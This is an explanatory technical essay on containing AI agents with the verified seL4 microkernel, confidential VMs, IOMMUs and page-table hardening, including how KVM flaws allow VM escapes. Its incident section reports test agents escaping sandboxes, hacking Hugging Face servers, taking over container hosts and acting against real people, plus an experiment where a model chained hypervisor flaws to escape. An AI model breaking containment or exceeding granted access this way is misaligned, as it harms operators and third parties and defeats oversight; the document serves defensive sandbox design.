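# Isolating AI agents with a small verified kernel and hardware protection: seL4, trusted execution environments, IOMMUs and memory encryption

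## Why the kernel under an AI agent matters

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as running code or calling tools. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model picks, adds the result to the conversation and repeats until the model answers in plain text. On an ordinary computer, the tools may include a command line, a file system and a network connection, so a coding agent can download packages, compile software and start services much as a human developer would. Other agents pay bills or answer customers, and have authority over their users' accounts.

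Operators want to limit AI agents because the model may choose a harmful action by itself, or because someone may plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Training makes both less likely but can't rule them out, so operators add limits outside the model. They may filter the tools the agent can call, use a proxy to control which sites it can reach, or run it in a container or virtual machine. These limits are also software, and Alhindi (2026) argues in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* that a limit is "only as strong as the code that enforces it" and that today's enforcing code is too large for anyone to verify. The rest of that code depends on the operating system's kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel can bypass even a flawless tool filter running on it.

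One response is to run the agent on a far smaller kernel and add hardware that checks memory accesses and encrypts memory. One such kernel is seL4, whose developers have proved mathematically that its code matches its specification.

### Privilege, kernels and virtual machines

Processors run code at different privilege levels. In user mode a program can compute and use its own memory, but it needs the operating system's help to open a file or send a packet. Code in kernel mode controls the hardware directly. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in this mode. It keeps programs apart largely through page tables, the data structures that map the addresses a program uses to physical memory. Two programs can both use address 4096 and reach different bytes, because each has its own page table. A program cannot read or write memory that its page table does not map.

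A container gives a program its own view of files and network, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. A virtual machine (VM) imitates a whole computer, so the software inside has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor runs beneath the guest kernel at an even higher privilege level and uses additional page tables to control which physical memory each VM can use. The host is the machine's main operating system and hypervisor together. On Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. A user-mode program, commonly QEMU, imitates the VM's disks, screen and network card.

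Network cards, disks and graphics processors use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the processor or the page tables it applies. An IOMMU is separate hardware that translates and checks these accesses, using tables that the kernel or hypervisor sets up.

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a security guarantee is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. When Linux isolates two programs from each other, the TCB includes the entire running kernel. File-system code in Linux has the same privilege as page-table code, so a serious flaw in either can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

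A kernel's size matters because more code usually means more bugs. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts Linux at about 20 million lines of source code and seL4 at about 10,000. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives tens of millions for mainstream systems and 10,000 to 12,000 for seL4. Gernot Heiser's group in Sydney developed seL4, so these figures are not independent, but no way of counting lines would close a gap of three orders of magnitude. The 2026 article cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, which implies 20,000 to 60,000 bugs in 20 million lines and 10 to 36 in a kernel of seL4's size before verification. The comparison slightly favours seL4, because much of the Linux source is drivers for hardware that any given machine lacks, and most bugs are of no use to an attacker. Still, Linux has about ten critical exploits a year, by Heiser's reading of the public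 vulnerability list.

seL4 is small because it leaves things out. It is a microkernel: it provides address spaces, threads, control over processor time and a way for one program to call another, while drivers, file systems and network code run as user-mode programs. An attacker who takes over the network code then holds only what the network code could reach. Heiser reports a study by the same group, which judged that a microkernel design would eliminate 29% of the known critical Linux compromises and reduce another 55% to something less than critical. That leaves 16% as bad as before. Small size alone is no guarantee either, since commercial microkernel systems such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical vulnerabilities of their own. And the work moved out of the kernel still has to happen somewhere: a program that stores its data through a user-mode file system depends on that file system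 to store it correctly, even if the rest of the machine does not.

### Two directions of protection

A kernel protects the system from the programs that run on it. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, a page by Reshetova and Bilbao in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the traditional Linux threat model, in which the main attacker is in a user-mode program and the hardware, firmware and bootloader beneath the kernel are trusted. This model fits an operator who runs an agent on their own machine, where the agent is the potential attacker.

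Cloud customers have the opposite worry, because their software runs in a VM on somebody else's host, which can traditionally read and change everything in the VM. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose contents the host should be unable to read or change. A confidential VM is a VM that runs as a TEE; AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is CCA. The host still starts and stops the VM and allocates its memory and processor time. It can withhold these at any time, which is why Reshetova and Bilbao leave denial of service out of their threat model. They do not assume that the host is malicious, but its software is so large that there is value in not having to trust it.

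A confidential VM keeps the host out of the agent's memory, but containing an agent means protecting the host and other systems from it. The VM doesn't limit what the agent sends over the network, which files it changes on a shared disk or whose passwords it uses. Host software normally handles the VM's network and disk requests, so the agent can still attack flaws in that software. The operator also can no longer use the host to inspect the agent's memory.

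Putting a guard inside the same confidential VM as the agent doesn't help much either. The guard is then safe from the host, but not from an agent that takes over the guest kernel. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem and proposes a second confidential VM for the guard.

So containment requires control over everything the VM can reach: its network, storage, shared memory and devices, and the services at the other end of each connection. Agents can misuse this access without escaping, as happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. Some of the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. They never left their sandbox, according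 to SecurityBrief UK, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A perfect kernel would not have prevented these actions, because the agents misused a connection that the testers had given them.

### What agents did in 2026

OpenAI restricted its agents' network access, but the restriction failed in July 2026. The company was measuring its models' hacking skills, with certain safeguards off, in containers that had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent gained full control of the VM around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but outbound network controls blocked it. It then got out by exploiting the package service. Agents went on to run code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to their test tasks.

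Later that month, in separate activity, agents exploited a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to take over the machine running a container. Containers are vulnerable to such attacks because they share the host's kernel. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in VM-based sandboxes, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent layer in the surrounding cluster, so that a single failure no longer lets the code escape. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

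A move from containers to VMs helps only if the VMs hold, and the security company Trail of Bits argued in August 2026 that ordinary ones will not. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an experiment in which an engineer gave GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, free run of a standard QEMU/KVM virtual machine and told it to read a file on the host. The engineer counts three escapes, updating the machine after each of the first two:

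- The agent built an attack on a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. The attack crashed the host and did not get the agent out, so this one is better described as a near miss.
- After a kernel update, the agent combined two flaws in the library that provides the VM's networking. One was public. The library's developers had fixed the other without marking it as a security problem, and the engineer's Linux distribution had shipped neither fix.
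- After the engineer rebuilt QEMU and the library from the latest source, the agent chained four flaws, three of them previously unknown, in QEMU, the networking library and KVM.

These results come from one engineer using one machine, and the set-up favoured the agent in some respects. The host ran Debian 12, an older release that receives fixes slowly, and its protections against processor flaws were off. The missing protections seem not to have mattered much, because the agent tried to exploit processor flaws, found the results too unreliable and switched to another method. The agent also started outside the VM so that it would survive crashes, which left some room for cheating. These conditions do not account for the third escape, which relied mostly on flaws that no update could have fixed at the time.

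The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, a stripped-down alternative to QEMU designed for security, but it did lock up the host through Linux kernel flaws for which fixes already existed. This is roughly what one would expect, because Firecracker exposes much less code to the agent but still relies on KVM, and therefore on Linux.

Models have since become better at this. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated and hardened company network with no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the tally as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also reports a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost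 of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Zero Energy also measured only breaking into a network, which is a different task from breaking out of a VM. But OpenAI puts both models in its "Critical" category for cyber capability, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that. OpenAI reserves the category for models that can, without human help, build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A hypervisor is a hardened target, so anyone who designs a sandbox now has to assume that the program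 inside can read the sandbox's source code and find unreported flaws in it.

### Page tables, device access and measurement

Page-table management is the clearest example of code beneath an agent that matters far more than its size suggests. Two of the four flaws in Trail of Bits' last escape were in this code. In both, KVM kept using a record of the guest's memory layout after the guest had changed the layout, which broke the basic guarantee that a VM can write only to its own memory. The attack required full control of the inside of the VM, which operators tend to give a coding agent. Linux developers have fixed both flaws in the main kernel source, though one of the fixes had not reached the engineer's distribution. Page-table errors are so damaging because the processor applies whatever the table contains. A single wrong entry can give the guest access to the host's memory, and no later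 check will catch the mistake unless the hardware keeps a separate record of who owns each page.

Control of DMA gives an attacker a second way to reach the same memory. If a VM has direct access to a graphics processor or network card, software in the VM can instruct the device to write to an address of its choosing. The processor's page tables don't restrict these writes, even if they are correct. Heiser describes systems that run a complete Linux driver in a VM on seL4 and rely on the IOMMU to keep the driver's device from accessing memory outside that VM. If the IOMMU is off, starts too late in the boot process, or has one entry that covers too much memory, an attacker who controls the driver can overwrite the kernel.

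All of this assumes that the machine is running the kernel its operator thinks it is running. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or settings, recorded before they take effect. At startup, each stage measures the next before handing over control. The resulting chain allows attestation, a signed report of the measurements that a remote party can check. For a confidential VM, the chain has to cover the firmware, the bootloader, the kernel and the kernel's command line, because the host typically supplies them all. Reshetova and Bilbao treat each of these as untrusted until attestation has verified it. Omitting any one of them leaves a gap. For example, a command-line option can switch off a protection in a kernel whose own measurement is correct. seL4 also depends on what was started, because its proofs assume a correct boot and don't apply to a machine that has started something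 else. Even a complete chain covers only what the machine started with. Abdollahi and colleagues caution that attestation cannot prove that the measured software has stayed uncompromised since, or that the agent running on it is honest.

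## The seL4 kernel and what is proved about it

seL4 owes its small size to the minimality principle, which the computer scientist Jochen Liedtke set out in 1995: a kernel should contain nothing that user-mode programs could do instead. seL4 therefore leaves almost all decisions about who gets which resource to user-mode programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, count only six system calls. Five of them require the caller to hold authority over some object, and the sixth just gives up the processor.

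A practical reason for being this strict, according to Heiser, is that the effort of verifying a program grows with the square of the size of its specification, so a kernel with a specification twice as large would take about four times the work. The usual solution of splitting a program into modules and checking each one alone doesn't work well here, because the functions that remain in a minimal kernel depend heavily on one another.

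### Capabilities and memory

A program on seL4 can act on a page of memory, a thread or a communication channel only if it holds a capability for it. Each capability points to one object and specifies what its holder may do with that object, and no program can forge one. The kernel keeps capabilities in its own memory, in containers called CNodes, so a program can use a capability through a system call but cannot write one. A protection domain is a program with its own address space and set of capabilities.

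Linux, by contrast, mostly checks which user a program runs as and whether that user may open the file. This allows confused deputy attacks, in which a program without access to a file tricks a more privileged service into accessing it. With capabilities, the caller can pass along its own capability for the object, and the service can use that instead of its wider authority. Heiser concludes that seL4 is not prone to these attacks. This is a fair description of the kernel's access checks, but an agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy that no kernel can detect. If one protection domain holds capabilities for both a private mailbox and an internet connection, a malicious email can still get the agent to send the mailbox's contents over the connection, so the designer has to split those capabilities between protection domains.

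seL4 manages memory through capabilities too. A conventional kernel keeps a heap, a pool of memory from which it takes what it needs for new internal records. A program that starts enough threads or opens enough files can drain the pool and hurt everyone else. seL4 has no heap, and works like this instead:

1. At startup, the kernel sets aside memory for its fixed data and for a stack of limited size. It hands capabilities for all the remaining free memory to the first user-mode program.
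2. Free memory has the type "untyped". Whoever holds the capability for it can ask the kernel to retype it, which turns some of it into a specific kind of object, such as a page table, a CNode or the record that describes a thread. The kernel checks that the new object lies inside the untyped region and overlaps nothing else, and then returns a capability for it.
3. To get memory for ordinary data, a program retypes untyped memory into frames and inserts the frame capabilities into a page table. Frames are the only objects that hold user data, so no program can map a page table or a CNode and edit it directly.
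4. The holder of a capability can derive another one from it, with the same rights or fewer, and give it to a different protection domain. The kernel records who derived what in a tree.
5. The holder can revoke the capability later, which also removes everything derived from it. When the original capability for an object goes, its memory becomes untyped again.

A program therefore has to supply the memory for any additional data the kernel stores for it. Suppose an operator gives an agent's protection domain 64 megabytes of untyped memory, and the agent starts threads in an endless loop. The agent uses up its 64 megabytes and gets an error. Other programs lose no memory, and the kernel cannot run out because it never draws on a pool of its own.

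The danger arises when memory changes type. If the kernel turned an old page table into a frame while a thread was still using the page table, the frame's owner could write arbitrary page-table entries and reach any memory on the machine. Searching the whole system for leftover references would be slow, so seL4 relies on one quick check of whether the untyped capability has any descendants in the tree.

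A 2009 paper by Gerwin Klein, Heiser and colleagues, which announced the first seL4 proof, explains why this check is enough. At least one capability exists for any object that still refers to other objects, and any capability for something inside an untyped region descends from the region's untyped capability. So if the untyped capability has no descendants, there are no capabilities for anything in the region, and no object there still refers to others. The kernel also keeps references symmetric. If one object points to another, the kernel can find the first from the second, and it uses this to clear the pointers before it deletes anything. These are among more than 150 rules that the team proved hold in every possible execution of the kernel.

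### From specification to machine code

The central proof, of functional correctness, compares three descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification states what each operation does, the executable specification adds how it does it, using concrete data structures, and the C code is the kernel itself. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of an argument supplied by people.

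The scheduler shows how the levels relate. The abstract specification says only that the kernel picks some runnable thread, or idles. The executable specification narrows this to taking turns by priority, and the C code does it with queues of threads. A lower level may settle a choice that a higher level left open, but may not do anything that the higher level rules out. This relation is called refinement:

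behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

Every behaviour of the C code, in other words, is one that the specification allows. Nobody can list all the behaviours, so the team proved the relation one step at a time. They defined a relation R that holds between a state σ of the specification and a state s of the C code when the two describe the same situation. Then they showed, for every possible step of the C code:

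if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

Each step of the code has a matching step in the specification that keeps the two in agreement, so if they agree at the start, they agree after every later step.

The proof assumes that a user program can change anything it has access to, in any way, so it covers friendly, buggy and hostile programs, including an AI agent of any skill. This is the main reason to use a verified kernel now that AI models can find unknown flaws in hardened systems. Reading all of seL4's source code would not help an agent break the verified part, because the proof covers every sequence of calls the agent could try, so it would have to attack something the proof leaves out.

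One such thing is the compiler, since processors run machine code and not C. seL4's developers compile it with GCC, which is far larger than the kernel and probably has bugs. RISC-V International mentions a second risk, that the compiler and the kernel's developers interpret C's rules differently. Verifying GCC would be a huge job, so the seL4 team checks its output instead, which is called translation validation. The tools take the finished binary, use a formal model of the processor to work out what its instructions do, and have automatic solvers show that this matches the C code:

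behaviours(binary) ⊆ behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

The first link is slightly weaker than the second because, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, it relies on solvers outside Isabelle/HOL. As a result, no single proof assistant has checked the whole chain as one theorem.

### What functional correctness rules out

Functional correctness rules out most of the ways attackers normally break kernels, provided the proof's assumptions hold. Heiser and colleagues list some of the consequences: the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer, never loops forever, and cannot be subverted through buffer overflows or malformed arguments.

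The proof does not show that the specification is good. The 2009 paper concedes that a cynic could say the proof shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. But it argues that the specification is much easier to examine, since it is a third of the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, and that whole classes of bugs cannot occur in it.

Both sides have a point, as a flaw on 64-bit Arm suggests. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, finished the functional correctness proof for that architecture in 2024. During the later proof of integrity, a security property, two people independently noticed that the kernel could sometimes undo a change that a virtual machine's controlling program had made to the VM's timer. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) lists the fix. If the code matched its specification,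 as the earlier proof implies, then the specification presumably had the same flaw, which was found only during the integrity proof.

A correct specification can also allow behavior that people don't expect. According to seL4's own list of caveats, anyone who reuses an address space for a new purpose should first delete the old frame capabilities for it. The kernel doesn't do this automatically, and a program that keeps an old capability may still be able to remove some of the new owner's mappings. This behavior follows the specification, so the functional correctness proof doesn't rule it out.

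### Integrity and confidentiality

To narrow this gap, the team proved further theorems about the specification, which carry over to the C code. The first is integrity: a component can change only what its capabilities permit. In simplified form, if component p runs and the system goes from state s to state s′, then for every object x:

if x differs between s and s′, then p had permission to change x

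This lets a designer leave most of the code in a system unverified. *seL4 enforces integrity*, the paper that introduced the proof, gives the example of a device connected to several separate networks. A large, untrusted copy of Linux does the routing and only ever gets access to one of the networks, while a small trusted program has access to all of them. Because the kernel confines Linux, the designer needs to verify only the small program. The same reasoning would apply to a system that runs an agent in place of Linux and uses a small program to control what the agent can reach.

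Confidentiality is harder, because stopping a program from reading a secret does not stop the secret from leaking, as microkerneldude's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021) points out. In a kernel with a heap, for instance, one program could use up memory or leave it free, and another could pick up the signal by checking whether its own requests fail. The theorem therefore compares two possible runs of the system. Take two states, s and t, that differ only in things p has no permission to learn, and let the system take the same step from each:

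if s and t look the same to p, then s′ and t′ look the same to p

Nothing p can observe then depends on the secret. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* presented its proof of this property as the first to cover the C code of a general-purpose microkernel. The proof covers leaks through anything the kernel stores, but not leaks through timing.

Both theorems hold only if the designer sets up the system properly, according to *seL4 Proofs*, a page by the seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel. Integrity requires that components meant to be isolated have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between the domains of a special scheduler, which gives each group of programs fixed slots of processor time, and not between arbitrary threads. Until 2026, developers had to compile one fixed timetable into the kernel. According to Proofcraft (2026),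 version 15.0.0 lets a system load timetables while it runs, with a matching proof, so VMs can have long slots while they start up and shorter ones afterwards.

The Foundation counts availability as a third security property, meaning that a program cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources. Memory availability follows largely from the kernel having no heap. For processor time, the mixed-criticality version of seL4 (MCS) can give a program a strict budget, such as 2 microseconds in every 10, so that an agent stuck in a loop cannot keep the program that supervises it from running.

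### The effort behind the proofs

Heiser reports that the first proof covered 8,500 lines of C (8,700 in the original paper) and took 200,000 lines of proof script and 11 person-years. The 11 person-years include only the work specific to seL4. With the tools and libraries the team had to build, the total was about 20. The proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014 and are now well over a million, because each new processor architecture and security property adds more.

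Verification of seL4's C code uncovered 144 defects, in addition to 16 that student projects and a port to x86 had found before verification began in earnest. Together, these come to about 18 defects per 1,000 lines, far above the rule of thumb of one to three, though the code was young and had seen little testing. Most of the 144 were typos, misread specifications or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

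### Which versions have which proofs

These proofs apply only to verified configurations of seL4, each of which is a specific processor, platform and set of build options. If a developer changes an option, the proofs may no longer hold. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the proofs for each configuration, but it is out of date. It still describes the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm as in progress, although Proofcraft finished that in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in August 2026. It also omits the binary proof for RISC-V, an open processor architecture, although the Foundation announced that proof in *Proof that seL4 enforces integrity established for RISC-V*. The corrected list follows, with a dash where there is no completed proof on record.

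| Configuration | Processor and example platform | Runs VMs | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM | 32-bit Arm, i.MX 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARM_imx8mm | 32-bit Arm, i.MX 8M Mini | No | Yes | – | – | – |
| ARM_HYP | 32-bit Arm, Tegra K1 and Exynos 5 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| ARM_MCS | 32-bit Arm, i.MX 6 | No | Executable specification only | – | – | – |
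| AARCH64 | 64-bit Arm, Tegra X2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| RISCV64 | 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RISCV64_MCS | 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | No | Yes | – | – | – |
| X64 | 64-bit x86, standard PC | No | Yes | – | – | – |

Most agents need Linux, and on seL4 that means running Linux in a VM. AARCH64 (64-bit Arm) is the only configuration that can run VMs and also has the integrity and confidentiality proofs, so the 2026 result matters for most agents. Extending the proofs took new techniques. In a talk about the work, Barry (2026) explains that part of a virtual processor's state sits in physical registers, whose contents can persist when the kernel switches between programs. AARCH64 still has no binary proof, so its users have to trust the compiler.

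Much less is proved about seL4 on x86, which many servers use. The proof covers only functional correctness, and it applies only when hardware support for VMs is switched off. No proof therefore applies when an operator runs an agent's VM on seL4 on an Intel or AMD machine, although the kernel is small and shares much of its code with a verified one.

All of these configurations also use a single processor core. seL4 can run on several cores, but that version has not been verified, and its developers do not expect it to meet the strongest form of confidentiality. As an intermediate step, Proofcraft is working on proofs for a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own share of the memory. Each copy behaves much like the single-core kernel in the existing proofs.

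MCS is further along. Proofcraft completed its functional correctness proof on RISC-V in June 2026 and is moving the proof to 64-bit Arm. In March 2026, Heiser expected MCS verification to finish in 2027. Until then, an Arm system can have proofs of integrity and confidentiality, or strict processor budgets for each program, but not both.

The ARM configuration also has a proof, not listed in the table, that the program that sets up the system at boot gives each component the capabilities the developer specified. On other configurations, users must trust the set-up code without this proof, although Proofcraft has started on one for 64-bit Arm.

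### What the proofs assume

Heiser writes that verification takes the kernel out of the trusted computing base. That is too generous, because the kernel still has to work correctly. The proof does replace trust in about 10,000 lines of C with trust in a shorter list, most of which comes from the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- Assembly code: about 340 lines on Arm, which handle entry to and exit from the kernel and talk directly to the hardware, are correct.
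- Hardware: the processor and memory behave as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with them.
- Caches and the TLB, which stores recent address translations: the kernel manages both correctly.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines load the kernel properly and leave it in a correct starting state.
- The kernel's own use of virtual memory: the developers identified by hand all the conditions that keep its view of memory consistent.
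- DMA: devices that access memory directly are either absent or well behaved.
- Side channels: the hardware model includes every way for information to leak, which the Foundation says is untrue of timing. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.
- The compiler and linker: they work correctly, on configurations without a binary proof.
- Logic and tools: higher-order logic is consistent, and the proof assistant has checked this proof correctly.

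The last assumption is the least worrying. Isabelle/HOL is built so that only a small core has to be correct, and a separate program can check its proofs. The Foundation advises anyone with doubts about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first.

The DMA assumption matters far more in practice, since almost any useful machine has devices that use DMA. No verified configuration covers the IOMMU that would restrict which memory those devices can access. The hardware assumption is also broad. Rowhammer, for example, is a fault in which repeated access to one part of a memory chip flips bits in another part. A program that could flip the right bit in a page table would bypass the kernel's memory protection, even if the kernel had no bugs.

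### The defect record

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof. The project runs hundreds of tests on every code change, and products have used the kernel for over a decade. This record is partly true by definition, because a valid proof rules out any bug that would contradict it, and any bug outside the proof counts as unverified. But the proof could have been flawed, or the model of C could have been wrong in a way that mattered, and years of testing have not revealed either problem.

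Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a functional correctness proof, also provide some outside evidence that this kind of proof works. Researchers used about six years of processor time to test it and found none of the middle-stage bugs they had found in every other C compiler they tested.

Unverified parts of seL4 have had bugs all along, though fewer than normal software by the Foundation's estimate. Some of them were serious:

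- The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer crash on Arm systems that ran VMs on several cores. An attacker needed control of a virtual processor object.
- Version 14.0.0 fixed a crash in the unverified support for VMs on x86, which had been there since version 4.0.0. The attacker needed the capabilities to create kernel objects.
- The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a VM escape on x86 that let an attacker run code in kernel mode. It required control of both the VM and the user-mode program that manages it.

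Each seL4 VM has its own managing program. Heiser argues in favour of this design that the program cannot break the isolation between VMs and so is not part of the system's TCB. The VM escape showed that it could break that isolation on the affected x86 versions. An agent with full control of its VM would have needed one more flaw, in the managing program, to reach the kernel. Trail of Bits' agent carried out a longer attack chain against QEMU.

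Version 16.0.0 also fixed two flaws that affected verified configurations, both in code that the proofs assume to be correct. The first was present in every earlier version and let a program crash the system on 32-bit Arm through cache maintenance. An attacker needed the authority to set up and remove memory mappings. Static systems, where the designer fixes every component and its capabilities in advance, don't generally give components that authority, but any program with untyped memory can acquire it. This is a good reason to give an agent only the finished objects it needs, even though seL4's memory model would let it safely manage its own untyped memory if the proofs' assumptions held.

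The second flaw let code in one VM overwrite the value of a processor register belonging to another, if the timing was right. This breached integrity on 64-bit Arm, in a configuration for which Proofcraft had already completed the integrity proof. The damage was limited to one register, and the Foundation rated the flaw medium severity. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the kernel saves and restores registers correctly when it switches between programs, and the kernel did not do so for this register.

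After these fixes, the developers audited unverified configurations and the code in verified configurations that the proofs leave out, and then released version 17.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues found. Attackers can use the proofs' assumptions to decide where to look for bugs, just as auditors can, so operators who rely on the proofs still need to install updates.

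## Page tables and hardware checks on who owns memory

seL4's proofs cover what the kernel writes into page tables, but they assume that the processor never acts on an out-of-date copy. Out-of-date copies and pointers caused several of the flaws that gave programs a way out of Linux VMs in 2026.

### From a program's address to physical memory

Processors divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. When a program uses address 10,000, the processor splits it into page number 2 and an offset of 1,808, because 10,000 = 2 × 4,096 + 1,808. If the page table maps page 2 to physical page 700, the processor accesses physical address 700 × 4,096 + 1,808 = 2,869,008. The entry for page 2 also determines whether the program may read, write or execute the page.

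A single list for a 48-bit address space would need 2³⁶ entries, nearly 69 billion, so page tables form a tree. On a typical 64-bit processor, the tree has four levels of tables with 512 entries each. Nine bits of the address select an entry at each level, and the remaining 12 bits give the offset within the page. Entries in the upper levels normally point to further tables, and those in the lowest level point to the program's pages. A processor register holds a pointer to the top table, and the kernel changes that pointer when it switches to another program.

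In a VM, translation has two stages. The guest kernel's page tables turn a program's address into a guest physical address, which the guest treats as real memory. The hypervisor's tables then turn that into an actual physical address:

physical address = T₂(T₁(program's address))

AMD calls the second table the nested page table, Intel calls it the extended page table and Arm calls it stage 2. An agent with full control of its VM can put anything in T₁, so only T₂ confines it.

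Translating in two stages is slow because the guest's page tables sit at guest physical addresses, which the processor has to translate before it can read each table. With four levels in each stage, that takes 4 × (4 + 1) + 4 = 24 memory reads before the program gets its data. Processors avoid most of this work with a translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations together with their access rights. Each TLB entry has a tag that identifies the program or VM it belongs to.

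The processor doesn't update the TLB when a kernel edits a page table. The kernel has to tell it to discard the old entry, which is called TLB invalidation, and on a machine with several cores it has to do this for every core that might hold a copy. The TLB is consistent if, for every program or VM v and every address a that it holds for v:

TLB(v, a) = T(v, a)

Here T(v, a) is the result the current page tables would give. To take a page away from a program safely, a kernel clears the page-table entry, invalidates the TLB and only then reuses the page. Until the kernel has invalidated the TLB, the program may still be able to use the old translation.

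### How mappings go wrong

The simplest error is a wrong mapping, where the kernel writes a page table entry with the wrong physical page or too many rights. The hardware then works as designed but gives the program access it should not have.

A stale TLB entry can do the same damage even when the page tables are correct. *CVE-2026-68093*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how two VMs on an AMD host could end up with the same TLB tag. KVM reuses a limited supply of tags and keeps a generation counter to tell old tags from new ones. But it reset the counter whenever a processor core was switched off and on again. A virtual processor that had been paused in the meantime could resume with an old tag that looked current, although KVM had since given that tag to another VM. The two VMs then shared cached translations. The reported symptom was a crash, and a guest can't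 normally switch off the host's cores, so this was probably more of a reliability problem than a way for a guest to escape its VM. The fix increments the counter each time instead of resetting it.

A more dangerous error is to reuse a page that a program can still reach. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) reports one on 64-bit Arm, CVE-2026-89775. For certain guest memory layouts, KVM miscalculated a size as zero and skipped the TLB invalidation. The guest could then still read and write a page that the host had freed. The harm depends on what the host puts in the page next, and Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, says a guest can use it to run code on the host. The attacker needs control of a guest on a host with nested virtualization enabled, an experimental feature on Arm that is off by default. Linux 6.18.51 and 7.2.5 contain the fix.

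Nested virtualization lets a VM run its own hypervisor and VMs. This creates three sets of page tables, but the hardware handles only two stages, so KVM must merge two of the sets into one and switch tables whenever control passes between the outer VM and the inner one. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* describes a bug in KVM's older page-table code, which nested virtualization brings back into use even on hosts that otherwise rely on the hardware's second stage. An attacker with full control of a VM could use this bug to take over the host and every other VM on it. Another KVM flaw, Zapscape, affects Linux 5.9 and later according to The Hacker News (2026), and its public demonstration also uses nested virtualization on AMD.

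An operator can block these attacks by turning off nested virtualization. This has little downside unless the agent has to run VMs itself, for example to test software in a phone emulator.

### CVE-2026-99312

In November 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Terra Security, used such a flaw to read about 127 GB of a server's memory from inside a VM rented from the cloud provider DigitalOcean (The Hacker News, *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory*, 2026). On a shared server, that memory can include data from other customers' VMs.

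The cause was a pointer that KVM failed to restore. For each virtual processor, KVM keeps a pointer to the top of the second-stage table. While a nested VM runs, the processor uses the nested VM's pointer, and when the nested VM stops, KVM should put the outer VM's pointer back. It skipped this step if a reset signal called INIT had stopped the nested VM. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) quotes the kernel developers' own description, which says that the outer VM then ran "with a stale MMU context". (The MMU, or memory management unit, is the hardware that translates addresses.)

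The stale pointer referred to a page that the kernel had already freed. Once the kernel reused that page as guest-writable memory, the guest could fill it with its own entries, which the processor would use as the second-stage table. Checking the real table would not have revealed the problem, because its entries were all correct and the processor was no longer using it.

In the DigitalOcean test, the researchers only read memory. They tested writing on their own server, where the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory to values they chose. Both tests started with full control of a VM. Only AMD hosts with nested virtualization were vulnerable, because Intel hypervisors always intercept the reset signal. Terra found that many cloud providers had nested virtualization off on AMD, but KBY Technologies notes that it is on by default according to the kernel's own record. Someone who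 runs agents on their own AMD server may therefore have been more exposed than a customer of a large cloud.

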